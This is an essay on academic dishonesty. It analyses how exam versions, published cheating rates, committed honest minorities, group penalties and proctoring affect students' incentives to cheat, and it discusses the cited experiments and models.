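Using two versions of a multiple-choice paper makes copying much less useful. Suppose a student would get 50% right on her own, and her neighbour gets 80%. If they have the same paper, copying all his answers gains her 30 points. If there is an even chance that his questions are in a different order, half the time she copies answers to the wrong questions and, with four options, gets about 25% right by luck. Her expected score from copying is then 52.5%, a gain of 2.5 points. This method fails if she can see which version he has.

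Drawing questions at random from a large pool has the same effect on students who get questions from someone who sat the exam earlier. These measures also make classmates less likely to cheat, which should reassure conditional cheaters. If each cheater leads others to cheat at the rate suggested by the service academies and Italian schools, a change that directly stopped four students could eventually stop six to twelve.

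Grading against a fixed standard doesn't change what a student gains by cheating, but she can no longer use the excuse that a cheater took her place. She may then feel as guilty about cheating when her classmates cheat as when they are honest, and that guilt could be enough to keep her honest whatever they do.

The format of assessment also matters. The Cheat Sheet's *Yet Another Survey Shows Cheating is More Common Online* reports on a survey of more than 1,600 German students, which found nearly twice as much cheating in online exams as in on-site exams. Social Science Space's *AI Doesn't Drive Student Cheating, It Just Hitches a Ride* (2026) describes a return from writing assignments to in-class tests. This makes cheating harder, but an hour-long test can't show whether a student can research and revise a long essay.

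Some students break rules they don't understand, and teaching them takes fewer resources than catching them. In a randomised trial described by the research centre J-PAL, Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob gave some students a tutorial on plagiarism. Almost all of them then answered questions about plagiarism correctly, compared with 87% of the other students. The students who took the tutorial didn't think teachers were any more likely to catch them, so the researchers believe it worked by educating students rather than frightening them. A similar tutorial might help with rules on AI, which students and teachers often understand differently.

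### When the truth about cheating backfires

Students who overestimate how much their classmates cheat may stop cheating when they learn the real figure. *Social Norms and Academic Dishonesty* (Beasley, 2009), a master's thesis, found that students overestimated their peers' dishonesty, and by more when those peers were socially distant. The Hechinger Report compares this with drinking, which students also tend to overestimate in others.

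Publishing the true figure persuades a conditional cheater to stop if

*true share of cheaters < her threshold ≤ share she had believed*

It persuades an honest student to start if

*share she had believed < her threshold ≤ true share of cheaters*

A student might cheat only if she thinks at least 35% of others do. If she believed the figure was 50% and learns that it is 25%, she stops. But if she had assumed it was 20%, the figure in Sarat's *47% of Harvard seniors admit to cheating* (2026) would tempt her to start. Sarat also asked a group of college students whether they had cheated in high school. Most raised their hands, and they didn't seem embarrassed, perhaps because they could see how many others had done the same.

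Students sometimes guess their peers' AI use accurately or even underestimate it. In *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), about 80% of high school students thought many or almost all of their classmates used AI in ways their teachers wouldn't approve of, and 75% admitted having done so themselves. In *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), students at a liberal arts college guessed that 64.5% of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork, while 62% actually used it at least occasionally. In the computing and engineering courses in *A Scaffolded GenAI Lab in Early Undergraduate CS* (2025), about 75% of students used AI for homework at least occasionally, but only half thought the figure was that high. Some of this use was presumably allowed. Where it wasn't, publishing the figures would have done little to reassure anyone and might have encouraged more use among students who had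 guessed too low.

Rauhut traces this danger to the sociologist Heinrich Popitz, who wrote that people obey a rule partly because they don't know how many others break it. Popitz called this the "preventive effect of ignorance". Rauhut also cites a study in which households learned how their energy use compared with their neighbours'. Heavy users cut back, but light users consumed more unless the message praised them. A college that publishes its cheating rate could likewise add that most students disapprove of cheating, if that is true.

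Experiments in *Who Doesn't?* found that people behaved less corruptly after reading that corruption was rare. Reading that it was common made no difference, apparently because they had already assumed so. Guy Curtis, who studies academic integrity, said in Times Higher Education's *Universities must 'break norms' to combat cheating* that students' beliefs about their peers can matter more than their own ethics, and that convincing students that nobody cheats can work much like stopping the cheating. But a college that understates cheating will lose its students' trust once they talk to each other. OECD's *Widespread AI-Assisted Cheating Among University Students in the US* (2026) reports that a quarter of students who use AI daily cheat with it, so a college could truthfully emphasise that three-quarters of them don't.

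### How many honest students would it take?

A committed minority can sometimes overturn a convention without anyone correcting beliefs or changing penalties. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members met in random pairs and each suggested a name for a face in a picture. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't.

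Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added people who always used a different one. In five groups these people made up less than 25% of the total, and by the end only 6% of the other members, on average, were using the new name. In the other five groups they made up 25% to 31%, and most members switched. In one comparison, a single extra person changed the outcome. Centola and colleagues warn that 25% isn't a universal threshold. In their model, the threshold depends partly on how many past meetings people remember.

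Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, tested how incentives change the size of the minority required. Their 1,020 participants, most of them in groups of 20, repeatedly chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, but one by one they came to earn more from green. Anyone who failed to match a random partner paid a penalty, which was higher when more of the group chose the other colour. A group could therefore stay on blue after everyone had come to prefer green. In the model, even players who don't expect to influence anyone gain by switching to green once its share reaches

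*tipping point = 50% − 50% × b ÷ p*

Here *b* is what a player gains from choosing her preferred colour, and *p* is the maximum penalty for failing to match.

| Tipping point | Extra condition | Groups that switched |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | None | 5 of 6 |
| 30% | None | 6 of 6 |
| 43% | None | 0 of 6 |
| 43% | A poll showed which colour players preferred | 5 of 6 |
| 43% | Players learned what people in other groups preferred | 4 of 6 |
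| 40% on average | Players set the penalty themselves | 1 of 6 |

Players who could set the penalty made it too high and trapped themselves. Those who switched early usually ended up with less money than they would have if everyone had stayed on blue.

These experiments probably make a return to honesty look easier than it is, because they leave out temptation. Once a group has adopted a new name or colour, nobody gains by going back. But a student who stops cheating gives up marks, and she may be tempted again even when everyone else is honest. In the formula, *b* is negative when the new behaviour involves a loss. If a student loses 40% as much by giving up cheating as she would from the maximum penalty for behaving differently from others, the tipping point rises to 70%, which no minority can reach.

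In the two-student exam, a student would be honest only if she believed that enough of her classmates were too, and the share she needed ranged from a third to 71%, depending on her guilt about cheating. Honest students are also harder to notice than people who keep typing a new name, because an honest exam looks much like a discreetly dishonest one from the next desk.

*Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about green behaviour. The same campaign can transform a population, have little effect or cause a backlash. It is most likely to succeed where the behaviour requires little sacrifice and many people dislike being better off than others.

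Andreoni and colleagues' poll may be the most useful idea for a college, because it measured what people wanted rather than what they did. Most students in a class full of cheaters may still prefer an honest class, and a poll could show them this without revealing how common cheating is. But a poll won't stop a student who votes for an honest class so that he can cheat in it.

### Punishing the innocent with the guilty

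A college could also punish a whole group when one member cheats. This gives students a reason to stop a friend before he cheats, but also a reason to cover for him afterwards. If everyone loses marks when the court convicts somebody, a witness who reports a cheater lowers her own grade.

Punishing a whole class for one student's cheating is also unfair. If each of 60 students in a class has a 5% chance of cheating, about 95% of such classes will contain at least one cheater. A college that caught every cheater would punish nearly every class, though on average about 57 students in each had done nothing wrong.

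Ganuthula and Singh (2025), in *Strategic Interactions in Academic Dishonesty*, analyse a narrower penalty that teachers in South Asia have discussed. When staff catch one student copying from another, the two swap papers and each has to finish the other's. Ganuthula and Singh argue that this deters copying better than ordinary penalties, because well-prepared students will guard their papers and unprepared ones will have to complete unfamiliar work. In their model, a student's grade after a swap is

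*β × the other's score + (1 − β) × γ × the score she could have got if prepared*

Here β is the share of the exam completed before the swap, and γ is how well she can finish someone else's paper.

But with some plausible values, the copier gains even when caught. Suppose that two students would each score 80 if they prepared and 40 if they didn't, and that β and γ are both a half. An unprepared student who copies and gets caught receives 60, 20 more than she would have got working alone. The prepared student, who may not have known that anyone was copying, drops from 80 to 40. A zero for the copier would be a better deterrent and wouldn't affect her neighbour's grade.

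Ganuthula and Singh acknowledge the unfairness and suggest protecting prepared students' grades, but this would give those students less reason to guard their papers. They also find that swapping may not stop two friends who each learn half the syllabus, since each can finish the other's paper. They propose field and laboratory tests but report none. The closest evidence comes from Jiang and Villeval's die game, in which players did not lie less after their group lost its earnings.

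### Does supervision make students less honest?

Supervision might weaken honesty by suggesting to students that cheating is common, or by making honesty seem like the proctor's responsibility. Economists call this crowding out, and the best evidence for it is indirect. Cagala and colleagues concluded from further experiments that their declaration had backfired because it weakened the norm of honesty, and a proctor could have the same effect. Their laboratory work doesn't strengthen the case, since the larger experiment found no sign that threats increase lying.

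Evidence also suggests that people become more honest when others can see them. Rauhut (2013), in *Preventive effect of ignorance*, summarises die experiments in which people who threw in pairs lied less on the first throw, and partners' honesty was correlated on the second. People also lied more online than in a laboratory. Isakov and Tripathy (2017), in *Behavioral correlates of cheating*, found that high school students were less dishonest in small ways when a teacher ran the task like a school test. In the German exam, close monitoring eliminated copying, so even if it weakened students' conscience, the risk of being caught was enough to deter them.

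Supervision gives conditional cheaters an extra reason to be honest, because they can see that their classmates would struggle to cheat. The two-student exam shows how this reassurance and crowding out could occur together. Suppose supervision reduces a student's guilt about cheating an honest classmate from 2 to 1.2. Without a penalty, she would then cheat once she thought the other student was 29% likely to be cheating, instead of 67%. An expected penalty of about 0.27 would restore the 67% threshold, and one above 0.5 would keep her honest whatever she believed about the other student.

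A take-home essay, however, has no proctor, and the expected penalty may be close to zero. If her guilt stays at 1.2 there, supervised exams will have made her more likely to cheat on coursework. A college could test for this by supervising exams in some randomly chosen courses and then comparing how much the same students cheat on unsupervised work, since measuring copying in the exam room can't reveal the effect.

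### What a code could keep

A college that supervises exams can keep most of its honour code, as Princeton has. The student court becomes more useful because proctors can give it evidence that student witnesses rarely provide. Levitt and Lin's case also suggests making the court independent enough that a dean can't cancel a hearing when parents complain.

The pledge is worth keeping if it names the specific acts the exam forbids, although any benefit is likely to be small. Since proctors can now do the formal reporting, students' duty to report could be replaced with a duty to act, which a student can still do by telling a friend to put the phone away. Students could also help write each course's rules on AI, which would reveal misunderstandings before anyone breaks a rule.

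Instructors could also preserve some trust by leaving short, low-stakes quizzes unsupervised. Students would gain little by cheating on them and would still get some practice at being honest when nobody is watching. Instructors could find out how many students were honest by including a few questions that nobody could answer without cheating, like those in the Chinese classroom experiments. But students who discovered the trap might reasonably doubt that the college had trusted them at all.
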